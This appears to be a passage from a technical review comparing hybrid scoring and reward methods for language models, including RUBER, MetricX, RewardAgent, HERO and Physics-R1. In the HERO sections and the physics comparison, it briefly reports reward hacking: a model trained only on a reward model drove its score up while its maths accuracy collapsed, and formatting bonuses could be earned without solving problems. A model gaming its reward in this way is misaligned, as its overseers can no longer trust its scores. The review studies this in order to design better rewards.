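The referenced scorer compares a chatbot's reply with the reply a person gave. It represents each word as a list of numbers, then combines the words of each reply into a single list by taking the largest and smallest values at each position. The score is the cosine similarity between the two replies' lists.

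The unreferenced scorer is a neural network that reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how well they fit together. Tao and colleagues trained it on about 1.4 million samples from Douban, a Chinese forum. For each message, they paired the real reply with one drawn at random, and minimised

max(0, Δ − *s*(real reply) + *s*(random reply))

where *s* is the network's score. The loss reaches zero once the real reply outscores the random one by the margin Δ.

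They then rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, and tried four ways of combining the two: the smaller score, the larger score, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean. Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good). One chatbot retrieved existing replies and the other generated new ones. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

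| Score | Retrieval chatbot | Generating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Referenced | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Unreferenced | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Larger of the two | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Human raters with each other, on average | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Three of the four ways of combining the scores did better than either score alone and came close to the agreement between people. The fourth, which takes the larger of the two scores, did worse than the reference-free score alone, because a reply then needs to score well on only one of them.

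The formula suggests that averaging worked because each score added information the other lacked. If the two rescaled scores had similar spreads, the retrieval figures imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between them. On the same assumption, the best possible weights would have reached only 0.47, so equal weights lost almost nothing.

However, the volunteers rated how satisfied they were with a reply, not whether it was correct. Much casual conversation has no correct reply, and the human reply used as the reference is just one of many reasonable ones. The unreferenced scorer learned to tell a relevant reply from a random one, so it should give a high score to "about 106 °C" as an answer about a boiling point, even if that figure is wrong. RUBER is therefore evidence that a hybrid can track satisfaction better than its parts.

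Even that result did not replicate in the closest follow-up. In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, Ghazarian, Wei and colleagues (2019) replaced RUBER's word representations with ones from BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. They collected ratings, from 1 to 5, of how appropriate 300 English replies were. Their best unreferenced scorer had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings. Combining it with a referenced score lowered the correlation to 0.49 when they took the larger of the two scores, 0.45 when they took the mean and 0.05 when they took the smaller. For RUBER's original scorer, adding a referenced score lowered the correlation from 0.28 to at most 0.22.

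Ghazarian and colleagues suggest differences in data or language as the cause. A weak referenced score would also explain it. If the two BERT-based scores had equal spreads and were uncorrelated, the 0.45 correlation for their mean implies a correlation of about 0.09 for the referenced score alone. No weighting of the two scores could then have raised the correlation above 0.56. The ranking of the combination rules also flipped, with taking the larger score going from worst to best, so a rule that works on one dataset may work poorly on another.

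### Translation metrics that take an optional reference

Machine translation's "hybrid" metrics are mostly input-flexible models, with no separate C and Q to weight. This makes the field less useful for testing hybrids than its many ratings by professional translators might suggest.

In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on examples with only the source text, only the reference, or both, so that it could learn how much to rely on each input and discount a bad reference. There is slight evidence that it did. On Chinese-to-English translations with poor references, it ranked 55.0% of pairs as the human raters did, against 54.5% for a version that always trained with a reference. With better references, the two were practically tied at 55.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point difference may be chance.

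A year later, the flexible model no longer had this small lead. For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues compared three models on translations of individual segments. The figures are the percentage of translation pairs that each model ranked the same way as the human raters.

| Model | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Nine other language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trained with a reference | 55.66 | 69.25 | 58.24 | 55.14 |
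| Input-flexible, given a reference | 55.45 | 69.14 | 57.72 | 54.87 |
| Input-flexible, no reference | 54.83 | 69.31 | 56.66 | 54.11 |
| Never trained with a reference | 54.97 | 69.42 | 57.21 | 54.34 |

The reference-based model was slightly ahead of the flexible one everywhere. Juraska and colleagues still chose the flexible model as their main entry in the 2025 competition because some test languages had no references. For English–Spanish, leaving out the reference helped a little.

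The labels for the three named language pairs are closer to correctness than RUBER's were. Professional translators marked each error using the source text, without seeing a reference, and assigned 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The lack of a reference may partly explain why the reference helps so little here. A source text already contains the meaning that the translation has to convey, whereas a factual question doesn't contain its answer.

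### Adding checks to a reward model

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a sum of separate scores in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. Their system, RewardAgent, takes the quality score from a reward model called ArmoRM and adds the scores from at most two checks, each with a weight of 1. A language model, GPT-4o mini in the main version, first selects which checks to apply based on the instruction.

The factuality check works on pairs of answers. Given the replies "206 °C" and "106 °C", it would go through these steps:

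1. Identify the factual claims on which the two answers differ, here the boiling point.
2. Write queries that would settle the difference.
3. Collect evidence, either from a Google search or from the language model's own memory.
4. Score each answer against the evidence.

The constraint check extracts requirements, such as a word limit, from the instruction, writes a Python script for each, and runs the scripts on the answer. Its score is the share of requirements the answer meets.

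All three test sets contain pairs of answers, and a checkable criterion determines which answer is labeled better. In the chat questions from RM-Bench and the knowledge questions from JudgeBench, the better answer is the factually correct one. In IFBench, which Peng and colleagues built, it is the one that meets every constraint in the instruction. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and the averages for ArmoRM alone are calculated from its scores on each subset.

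| Scoring system | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| Both checks replaced by a simple rating | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Factuality check replaced by a simple rating | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Constraint check replaced by a simple rating | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Full RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Full RewardAgent, right check chosen by hand | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

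The simple ratings come from asking GPT-4o mini directly how good an answer is. Adding them to ArmoRM barely helped on average, as one would expect from two quality judges with overlapping mistakes. Adding the checks helped a lot, and each check helped where it was relevant. The largest gain was on the hard half of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is written more elaborately. ArmoRM picked the correct answer there only 34.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while RewardAgent picked it 60.2% of the time.

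By default, though, GPT-4o mini generates the evidence for the factuality check from memory, so the score has no trusted reference, and the gain comes from making the model compare specific facts. Using Google search for evidence makes RewardAgent a full hybrid, but accuracy then fell from 68.2% to 60.7% on JudgeBench and from 73.1% to about 72% on RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material.

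Choosing the right check can matter more than how the scores are weighted. With the small Llama 3 8B model, the full system scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, slightly below the 55.5% it scored when simple ratings replaced both checks. The score rose to 73.1% when Peng and colleagues chose the right check by hand. That would make the Llama model a better fact-checker than GPT-4o mini, a surprising result that needs replicating.

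These results show that correctness checks improve a quality score. A hybrid is worthwhile only if the quality score also improves the checks, and the ablations don't test this because ArmoRM stays in the sum throughout. The factuality check alone might do just as well on JudgeBench. ArmoRM's accuracy there was close to chance, so by the formula it could add very little unless it was right where the check was wrong.

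### Three scores and no reference answer

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, did test each of their main scores alone. Their hybrid combines three:

- **Rubric score.** GPT-5 reads the prompt and writes a list of weighted criteria. A second model then marks an answer on each criterion as yes (1), part (0.5) or no (0), and the score is the weighted average.
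- **Global score.** The same second model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, which is then divided by 10.
- **Code score.** Scripts check explicit constraints such as length or required words, and the score is the share passed.

The reward is the unweighted average of whichever scores apply. No score uses a reference answer, so the reward combines quality scores with a check on form. The scripts can't detect a factual error.

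Weng and colleagues tested it on RewardBench v2, whose labels have several meanings. In its Factuality and Math sections, the better answer is the correct one. In PreciseIF, it is the one that follows an exact instruction. Ties tests questions with several correct answers, and the Safety and Focus sections are about whether a response is appropriate and on topic. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the scores were:

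| Scores used | Factuality | Math | PreciseIF | All six sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 76.8 | 84.4 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| Rubric | 69.4 | 84.8 | 54.4 | 77.0 |
| Rubric and global | 79.7 | 88.1 | 68.3 | 84.7 |
| Rubric, global and code | 79.5 | 88.1 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

In these results, the hybrid score beat its parts when the labels marked correctness. On Factuality, the rubric score was 7.4 points worse than the global score, yet adding it still raised the result by 2.9 points. The code score helped when labels depended on exact constraints, but not with facts. On RM-Bench, where most labels also mark correctness, the full hybrid scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for the global score alone.

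Some of the rubric score's gain may come from lower noise, because it averages many separate judgements. A fairer baseline would average several global ratings of the same answer. Also, GPT-5 writes the criteria, and for a maths problem those could easily include the right result, which would make the rubric a model-written answer key. Results with a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B, fit this explanation. Its Math score rose from 70.9 with the global rating to 82.5 with the rubric, whereas the stronger judge, which presumably needed less help, gained only 0.4.

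Weng and colleagues also checked the hybrid on 100 prompts with explicit constraints, scoring the same 16 answers to each prompt ten times. The top-ranked answer met every constraint 69.5% of the time with the code score included, up from 48.0% without it. But the same scripts supply the code score and determine whether an answer met the constraints. The test therefore shows that the code score has enough weight to change the ranking, but provides little evidence about whether the scripts are right.

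### Correct and preferred answers need different mixtures

The same extra information can help or hurt depending on what the labels mean. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave eight judge configurations a reference, a list of quality criteria, both or neither. These are grounded judges, since everything goes into one prompt, but the results separate the two kinds of label clearly. In a set of 316 long reasoning answers, the label records whether the final answer is correct. In a set of research reports, it records which report people scored higher. The averages across the eight configurations are:

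| What the judge received | Reasoning answers (correct) | Research reports (preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Criteria | 54.7% | 70.8% |
| Reference | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| Reference and criteria | 78.4% | 70.3% |

In all eight configurations, adding quality criteria to the reference lowered the judge's accuracy on the reasoning answers and raised it on the research reports. An evaluator who had only the research reports would conclude that quality criteria belong in the judge, even though they made it less accurate at checking final answers.

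The correlation formula gives the same kind of reversal. Suppose C and Q correlate 0.7 and 0.3 with correctness, 0.3 and 0.7 with people's preferences, and 0.5 with each other. Any weight on Q then makes the combined score track correctness less well, and any weight on C makes it track preferences less well. A developer who fits w to preference labels would therefore give the correctness score no weight, and the fitted mixture would look like an improvement.

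Real preferences are usually less extreme, and careful human raters do notice substance. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The resulting report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software at length but the actual problem in only a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Preference labels from raters this careful would favour a score based on substance rather than presentation.

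Some labels measure agreement with the reference. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) combined several metrics using about 100 human judgements for each type of task, and the combination tracked those judgements better than any single metric. Most of the metrics compare an answer with a reference, so the result is mainly about pooling correctness scores. The human assessors were told to treat the reference as true even where it was out of date. A combined score fitted to such labels will mark an up-to-date answer as wrong whenever the reference is out of date.

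## Does training on a combined reward produce more correct solutions to checkable problems?

A combined reward can produce more correct solutions, but not reliably. In the most detailed maths experiment, a model trained on a verifier and a reward model together solved more problems than models trained on either alone. In a physics experiment, a plain right-or-wrong reward mostly beat one that also gave credit for units and formatting. In a third project, penalising badly presented answers improved presentation but reduced accuracy somewhat.

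### How often maths verifiers are wrong

The maths experiment comes from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which introduced the HERO method. Tao and colleagues, a different team from RUBER's, first measured how well existing checkers recognise a correct answer. They used HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen to be hard to mark. Half have answers in complex formats that checkers tend to reject, and the other half are problems that a small model almost never solves. Three models answered every problem, giving 750 answers.

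In the table, *recall* is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, and *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, gives a score instead of a verdict, so its recall and precision depend on the minimum score set for accepting an answer.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict script | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
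| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| math_verify, as included in the training software verl | 68.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, score of at least 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, score of at least 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
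| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The strict script rejected correct answers over trivial differences. When the key was "f(x) = 2x", it rejected the same formula because the model had put it in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer. The Math-Verify library accepted that answer but rejected a correct list of ten numbers that the model had split across two boxes. The version in verl accepted both answers.

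These percentages imply that 386 of the 750 answers were correct. The strict script accepted 39 of them and one wrong answer. At a threshold of 1, the reward model accepted 354 correct answers and 169 wrong ones.

The best script was more accurate than the reward model at any threshold, so replacing it would be a mistake. But it still rejected 122 correct answers, a quarter of all its rejections. For the Math-Verify library, 40% of rejected answers were correct. Letting the reward model overrule the script wouldn't help much. If these 122 answers score at least 7 as often as other correct ones do, accepting every answer with such a score would recover about 76 of them but also accept 66 wrong answers.

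### How HERO combines the two scores

HERO lets the reward model rank answers only within the classes that the verifier has created. For each problem, it splits the sampled answers into accepted and rejected ones. It then finds the lowest and highest reward-model scores in each class and places every answer between them:

*u* = (score − lowest in class) / (highest in class − lowest in class + ε)

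where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is

- −α + 2α*u* for a rejected answer, which gives a range from −α to α
- 1 − β + 2β*u* for an accepted answer, which gives a range from 1 − β to 1 + β

For problems with easily checked answers, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05. For the other training sets, they used 0.1.

Suppose the reward model gives the four boiling-point answers raw scores of 2 (correct and plain), 7 (correct and well written), 9 (wrong and polished) and 1 (wrong and poor). With α and β at 0.05, their rewards are 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. The polished wrong answer has the highest raw score but can't get a reward above 0.05. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09. With α and β at 0.2, the plain correct answer's advantage would fall to +0.56 because style would count for more.

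The limits work only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. If the verifier rejects every answer, the band width cancels, as in the earlier all-wrong example, and the update is nearly identical to one from the reward model alone.

HERO also gives each problem a weight, which depends on how much the reward model's scores vary among its answers:

weight = *w*<sub>min</sub> + (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 + exp(−*k*(σ<sub>*u*</sub> − σ̄)))

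Here σ<sub>*u*</sub> is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for this problem and σ̄ is its running average across problems. The weight is meant to focus training on problems where the answers differ a lot. The main text limits the weight to between 0.5 and 2 with *k* = 5, while the appendix lists limits of 0.4 and 3 with *k* = 6 for the actual runs. With the appendix values, the weight covers almost its full range within one point of the average. It is 0.41 for a problem whose standard deviation is one point below average and 2.99 for a problem one point above.

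This weight may have no effect in the paper's formula, which multiplies the reward of every answer to a problem by the same number. If that happens before GRPO standardises the group's rewards, the mean and the standard deviation scale by the same factor and the weight cancels. The weight would matter only if it multiplied the advantages after standardisation, or if the run skipped the division by the standard deviation. The original paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that the weight multiplies the advantages, but it doesn't state the order. The version that Tao and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 has the same formula.

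If the weight does work as intended, a side effect is that problems where the verifier rejects every answer can get up to three times the normal weight, because their reward-model scores can also vary widely. This would happen when the reward model alone determines the update.

### HERO's results on two models

Tao and colleagues took their training problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large public collection. They generated solutions to 40,000 of its problems and ran the answers through verl's checker. They labeled 2,000 of the problems that passed "easy to verify" and 2,000 of those that failed "hard to verify". A problem could fail because its answer was awkward to check or because the solution was wrong, so the second set probably contains many problems that are just hard to solve. A third set mixed 1,000 of each.

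The experiments used two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. Each was trained first on 2,000 correct solutions it had generated, then with GRPO, using 8 answers per problem for Qwen and 16 for OctoThinker. The comparison models had the same starting point but were trained with only the verifier or only the reward model.

A script can check the answers on four of the tests: MATH500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. On the other two, HardVerify-Math and about 750 problems from a textbook collection, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

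| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy-to-verify tests | Qwen, hard-to-verify tests | OctoThinker, easy-to-verify tests | OctoThinker, hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
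| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all twelve comparisons. The reward-model baseline's results for Qwen appear to contain a copying error, because they are identical for the hard and mixed training sets on all four easy-to-verify tests. Correcting it probably wouldn't change the overall result.

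HERO's lead over the verifier varies a lot between tests. With Qwen and the easy-to-verify training set, HERO led by 8.1 points on AMC but only 0.5 on Minerva. On HardVerify-Math, it led by 12.2 points, or about 30 of the 250 problems. With OctoThinker, it was 3.2 points behind the verifier on that test but offset this with its results on the textbook problems. Tao and colleagues sampled several answers per problem on the easy-to-verify tests, which reduces the noise in testing a finished model but doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the same model again.

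For Qwen, the choice of problems mattered at least as much as the reward. Training on easy-to-verify problems with only the verifier gave scores of 58.3 and 57.1, slightly better than training on hard-to-verify problems with HERO. A developer who can collect more easy-to-verify problems should probably do that before building a hybrid. OctoThinker is a counterexample, since it did slightly better with HERO on the hard-to-verify problems.

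### Which part of HERO helped?

Tao and colleagues ran several variations with Qwen and the easy-to-verify training set. They label the second column of their tables "hard-to-verify", but HERO's entry of 73.2 is its score on HardVerify-Math alone. Its average over both hard-to-verify tests was 66.3. The figures below use HardVerify-Math throughout so that the variations can be compared with the baselines.

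| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Small language model as verifier (General Reasoner) | 58.6 | 62.8 |
| Larger language model as verifier (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| HERO without problem weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
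| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

The plain weighted sums did about as well as the verifier alone, so adding the reward model this way barely helped. A likely reason is the problem with unbounded quality scores described earlier, since the reward model's average score passed 30 in other runs. That doesn't explain why the sum with 90% of its weight on correctness had the lowest average on the easy-to-verify tests, but the sums' results differ by less than three points, which may just be noise.

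Banding accounts for most of HERO's lead. Without the problem weights, HERO scored 2.5 points higher than the verifier on the easy-to-verify tests and 8.4 points higher on HardVerify-Math. The weights appear to add another 1.2 and 3.8 points, respectively, but if GRPO cancelled them, the runs with and without weights used the same reward and the difference is due to chance. Using a larger reward model slightly raised one score and slightly lowered the other.

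Another variation used the reward model only on answers the verifier had rejected, or only on those it had accepted. When the reward model ranked the rejected answers and all accepted answers received the same reward, the trained model scored 61.4 on the easy-to-verify tests and 68.4 on the harder problems. The comparison scores, apparently from the opposite arrangement, were 59.4 and 62.2. So most of the benefit came from ranking rejected answers, and ranking correct ones added little, as one would expect on tests that count only correct final answers.

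A band width of 0.05 worked best with easily checked answers, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better with mixed ones, where the verifier makes more mistakes. Going wider reduced performance slightly. The width cancels when all answers in a group fall in one class, so these differences must come from groups with both accepted and rejected answers, or from chance.

The verifier also seems to protect the model from the reward model's weaknesses. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from around 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and practically zero at step 150. Accuracy reached about 80% before collapsing in the same way when they trained on mixed problems, and stayed near 80% when they trained on easy-to-verify ones.

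The model in the reward-model row of the main results scored 79.6% on MATH500 after training on hard-to-verify problems, so that row must come from before a collapse of this kind or from another run. A developer who kept training and watched only the reward would have ended up with a useless model. HERO limits this risk as long as some answers in a group are still correct, because a wrong answer that exploits the reward model then scores far below them. If every answer were wrong, the bands would no longer help.

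### A physics model did better with a simple reward

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared a *binary* reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a *dense* reward, which can take values in between. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes images as well as text as input, trained on 2,268 physics problems using a close relative of GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem. The verifier accepted a matching letter for multiple choice, a number within 1% of the answer key, or an equivalent formula.

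The dense reward started with the same 1 or 0 for correctness and then added:

- 0.10 for putting any final answer in a box
- 0.15 if the solution contained units and software recognised all of them
- 0.20 if it contained a fraction that software could read
- −0.25 if the answer broke conservation of energy or momentum, on problems with the data to check this

The total couldn't exceed 1, so a correct answer that incurred no penalty scored 1 regardless of its presentation, while a wrong answer could earn up to 0.45. Almost all the extra information was about the wrong answers, where HERO had found its second score most useful.

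Yang gives an example of a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four of the eight sampled answers are correct. These are the other four, with advantages calculated from the rewards (Yang prints slightly different ones):

| Final answer | Presentation | Binary reward | Advantage | Dense reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | Units and fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | Fraction only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
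| 19.8 | Units only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| None | Rambling | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.59 |

The answer of 19.8 is just outside the 1% tolerance and may come from a rounding error. The dense reward still ranks it below both answers of 42.0, because one of them has a fraction and the other has a fraction and units. The advantage of the correct answers barely changes, from +1.00 to +0.96.

Across training, the dense reward reordered 14.3% of the pairs of answers within a group. Yang reports that 87% of these reordered pairs were in the "all-wrong subgroup". The term probably means pairs in which both answers were wrong, even if other answers in the group were correct, because a filter had already removed problems that the model never solved.

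The next table compares the models after 60 steps. Yang trained the binary version three times with different random seeds and the dense version once. The middle column shows the binary run that used the same seed as the dense run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the tests except the multiple-choice one.

| Test | Before training | Binary, same seed | Binary, all three seeds | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
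| PhyX (multiple choice) | 73.7 | 78.0 | 77.4 to 78.0 | 78.3 |
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 to 43.4 | 23.3 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 30.4 to 37.0 | 37.7 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 to 48.0 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 25.0 to 28.2 | 19.2 |

The binary reward did clearly better on three of the four open-ended tests and about equally well on the fourth. On PhysOlym-A, a set of 500 olympiad problems that Yang compiled, even the worst binary-reward run beat the dense-reward run by 5.8 points. The PhysReason result is less convincing because the binary-reward runs differ from one another by 11 points.

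The result also depends on the judge. Yang had a second, more lenient model, Qwen3-32B, mark some of the same answers. It scored the dense model higher than the binary model from the same seed, by 53.5 to 51.9 on PhysReason and 56.1 to 52.5 on PhysUniBench. Yang argues that the dense reward trained the model to write neat, nearly correct answers that a lenient judge accepts. That would fit the reward, but Sonnet may also have been too strict with answers in that style. The two judges disagreed on almost a third of the dense model's PhysReason answers, and the second judge didn't mark the dense model's answers on the two olympiad tests, where the binary reward's advantage looks most reliable.

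### Why the maths and physics results differ

The most obvious difference is what the second score measures. HERO's reward model was trained on maths solutions whose final answers were known to be right or wrong, so its score estimates correctness. Tao and colleagues tested this on answers from one training step, using only groups that contained both accepted and rejected answers. The reward model scored an accepted answer above a rejected one 92% of the time in the median group and 79% on average across groups, where chance is 50%. In about one group in seven, it did little better or worse than chance.

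The physics bonuses are much less closely tied to correctness. The model can learn to add units and readable fractions to any solution without learning physics. A reward model trained on answers might at least prefer 19.8 to 42.0.

This explanation has a gap, because the check on HERO's reward model couldn't include groups with no accepted answers. In those groups, the reward model has to rank failed attempts at a problem that the model being trained may be unable to solve, and nobody has measured how well it ranks them. *H²R* also used a second score for reasoning rather than format, and giving credit to wrong answers there lowered accuracy, though only by two or three problems.

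HERO may also benefit from correcting the verifier's mistakes. When a quarter of the rejected answers are correct, ranking the rejected answers partly serves to find the correct ones. Suppose the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, but two are correct and the reward model ranks them highest. The model would learn nothing from this group if trained on the verifier alone, while HERO would reinforce the two correct answers. HERO can't do this in a group that also has accepted answers, because a wrongly rejected answer never gets a reward above 0.05 or 0.1 and will usually have a negative advantage.

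The results with other verifiers partly support this idea. Qwen2.5-7B compares each answer with the reference and should be better than the script at recognising unusual formats. Using it in place of the script raised the HardVerify-Math score from 61.0 to 68.0 without any reward model. On the mixed training set, this simpler method scored 58.0 and 63.3 on the two groups of tests, compared with 58.8 and 64.1 for HERO. For a developer whose problems have answers in unusual formats, a better verifier may provide most of HERO's benefit.

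False negatives can't fully explain HERO's gains, though. Its largest gains for Qwen came from training on problems whose answers had already passed the script, where wrongful rejections should be rare. On the easy-to-verify tests, the two language-model verifiers scored about the same as the script (58.1 and 58.6 against 58.3), and HERO scored more than 3 points higher than all three.

It also isn't entirely clear which script HERO used. The results tables name verl's version, which had a recall of 68.4% on the difficult answers, but the description of the experiments refers to the library, whose recall was 38.6%. A script with lower recall rejects more correct answers, which leaves more for the reward model to recover. Yang doesn't report the physics verifier's recall during training, but the physics problems were chosen to have short, closed-form answers, which should limit false negatives.

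The two projects also applied the second score to different groups of answers. HERO was designed to learn from problems where the verifier gives every answer the same mark. Yang filtered out the roughly 22% of problems that the model always or never solved, and the sampling method was meant to discard groups whose answers all received the same reward. The physics bonuses therefore acted mostly on groups where the binary reward already separated right answers from wrong ones, so they had less to add and could still do harm.

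The tests may exaggerate the contrast. HERO's biggest gain was on HardVerify-Math, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its average lead on script-checked tests was smaller, at 3.7 points. The physics comparison used a single dense run, and its result on PhysReason reversed with a different judge. Of the possible causes, the kind of second score seems most likely to matter, because a model can easily earn the physics bonuses without solving the problem. Training the physics model with HERO's bands and a physics reward model would test this directly.

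### Penalising presentation in correct answers only

A developer can also use the second score only to improve correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this with models that answer questions about images, either directly or after reasoning at length. They trained the direct mode to reduce four faults in the text that users see: leaked working, repetition, contradictions and reasoning that is only for show.

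A rule-based check compared the final answer with the reference, and a language model decided unclear cases. A second model, PatternRM, checked for the four faults. The penalty was 0.05 each for leaked working and repetition and 0.02 each for the other two, capped at 0.1 in total. A wrong answer always received a reward of 0 and a correct one received between 0.9 and 1, so quality affected the reward only when the answer was correct. If every answer in a group was wrong, the group produced no update.

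Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on about 44,200 problems in maths, logic and document understanding. For each size, they also trained a version with correctness as the only reward. The first two columns of results show average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks and on the four of those that test maths. The last two columns come from PatternEval, a set of 2,415 prompts that the team selected because they tend to provoke the faults.

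| Model | Reward | Ten benchmarks | Maths | PatternEval accuracy | PatternEval answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 75.8 | 78.6 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| | Correctness only | 77.9 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| | Correctness and penalty | 76.0 | 79.8 | 47.3 | 38.5 |
| 8B | Before training | 76.7 | 77.7 | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| | Correctness only | 79.6 | 82.2 | 50.6 | 44.3 |
| | Correctness and penalty | 78.9 | 80.9 | 50.7 | 30.0 |

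Training on correctness alone made both models more accurate but also increased the share of faulty answers by more than 7 points. With the penalty, that share fell well below its starting level. One of the three models that labelled PatternRM's training data also judged the final answers, so an independent judge may find a somewhat smaller improvement.

Wang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as marginal, which is fair for the 8B model. With the combined reward, it gained about three quarters as much on the ten benchmarks as it did with correctness-only training. The 4B model gained less than a tenth as much, improving by 0.2 points instead of 2.1. So a quality term can reduce accuracy even when it never rewards a wrong answer and lowers the reward for a correct one by at most 0.1.

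Their explanation is that a small model sometimes needs to write out its working and correct itself to reach the right answer. In direct mode, it can only do this in the visible reply, where PatternRM penalizes it. The larger model can more often give a short, clean solution, so the penalty affects it less.

The way the penalty was applied may also have added noise. To save computing time, PatternRM checked each answer with a probability of 60%. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct and all contain leaked working. If PatternRM checks five of them, those five get a reward of 0.95 and the other three get 1. Standard GRPO then gives the checked answers an advantage of −0.77 and the unchecked ones +1.29, although all eight have the same fault. This randomness averages out over many groups, but it makes individual updates noisier. Checking either all the answers to a problem or none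 of them would avoid this and take the same computing time on average.

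## Do combined rewards make long factual answers more accurate?

Combined rewards can stop a model from looking more accurate by saying less or changing the subject, but it is unclear how much they improve accuracy. In the main published experiment, the share of claims supported by evidence rose by 23 percentage points. A smaller reproduction found almost no gain, and changing the source of evidence can shift the measured share by about 20 points.

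### How to score a long answer

There is no simple answer key for a question like "What is triphosgene?", because a good answer could contain dozens of facts in any order. Evaluators therefore check long answers claim by claim. FActScore, a scoring method from 2023, does this for biographies, using Wikipedia as evidence. VeriScore, from 2024, covers any topic, skips statements that nobody could verify, and searches the web. Both follow roughly the same steps:

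1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. A search retrieves evidence for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims, S, divided by the total number of claims, T. This is the answer's *precision*.

The sentence "Triphosgene is a white solid that boils at about 106 °C" makes two claims. A search should support the first but not the second, so the sentence's precision is 0.5. Each answer gets its own score, whereas RewardAgent's factuality check covered only claims on which two answers differed.

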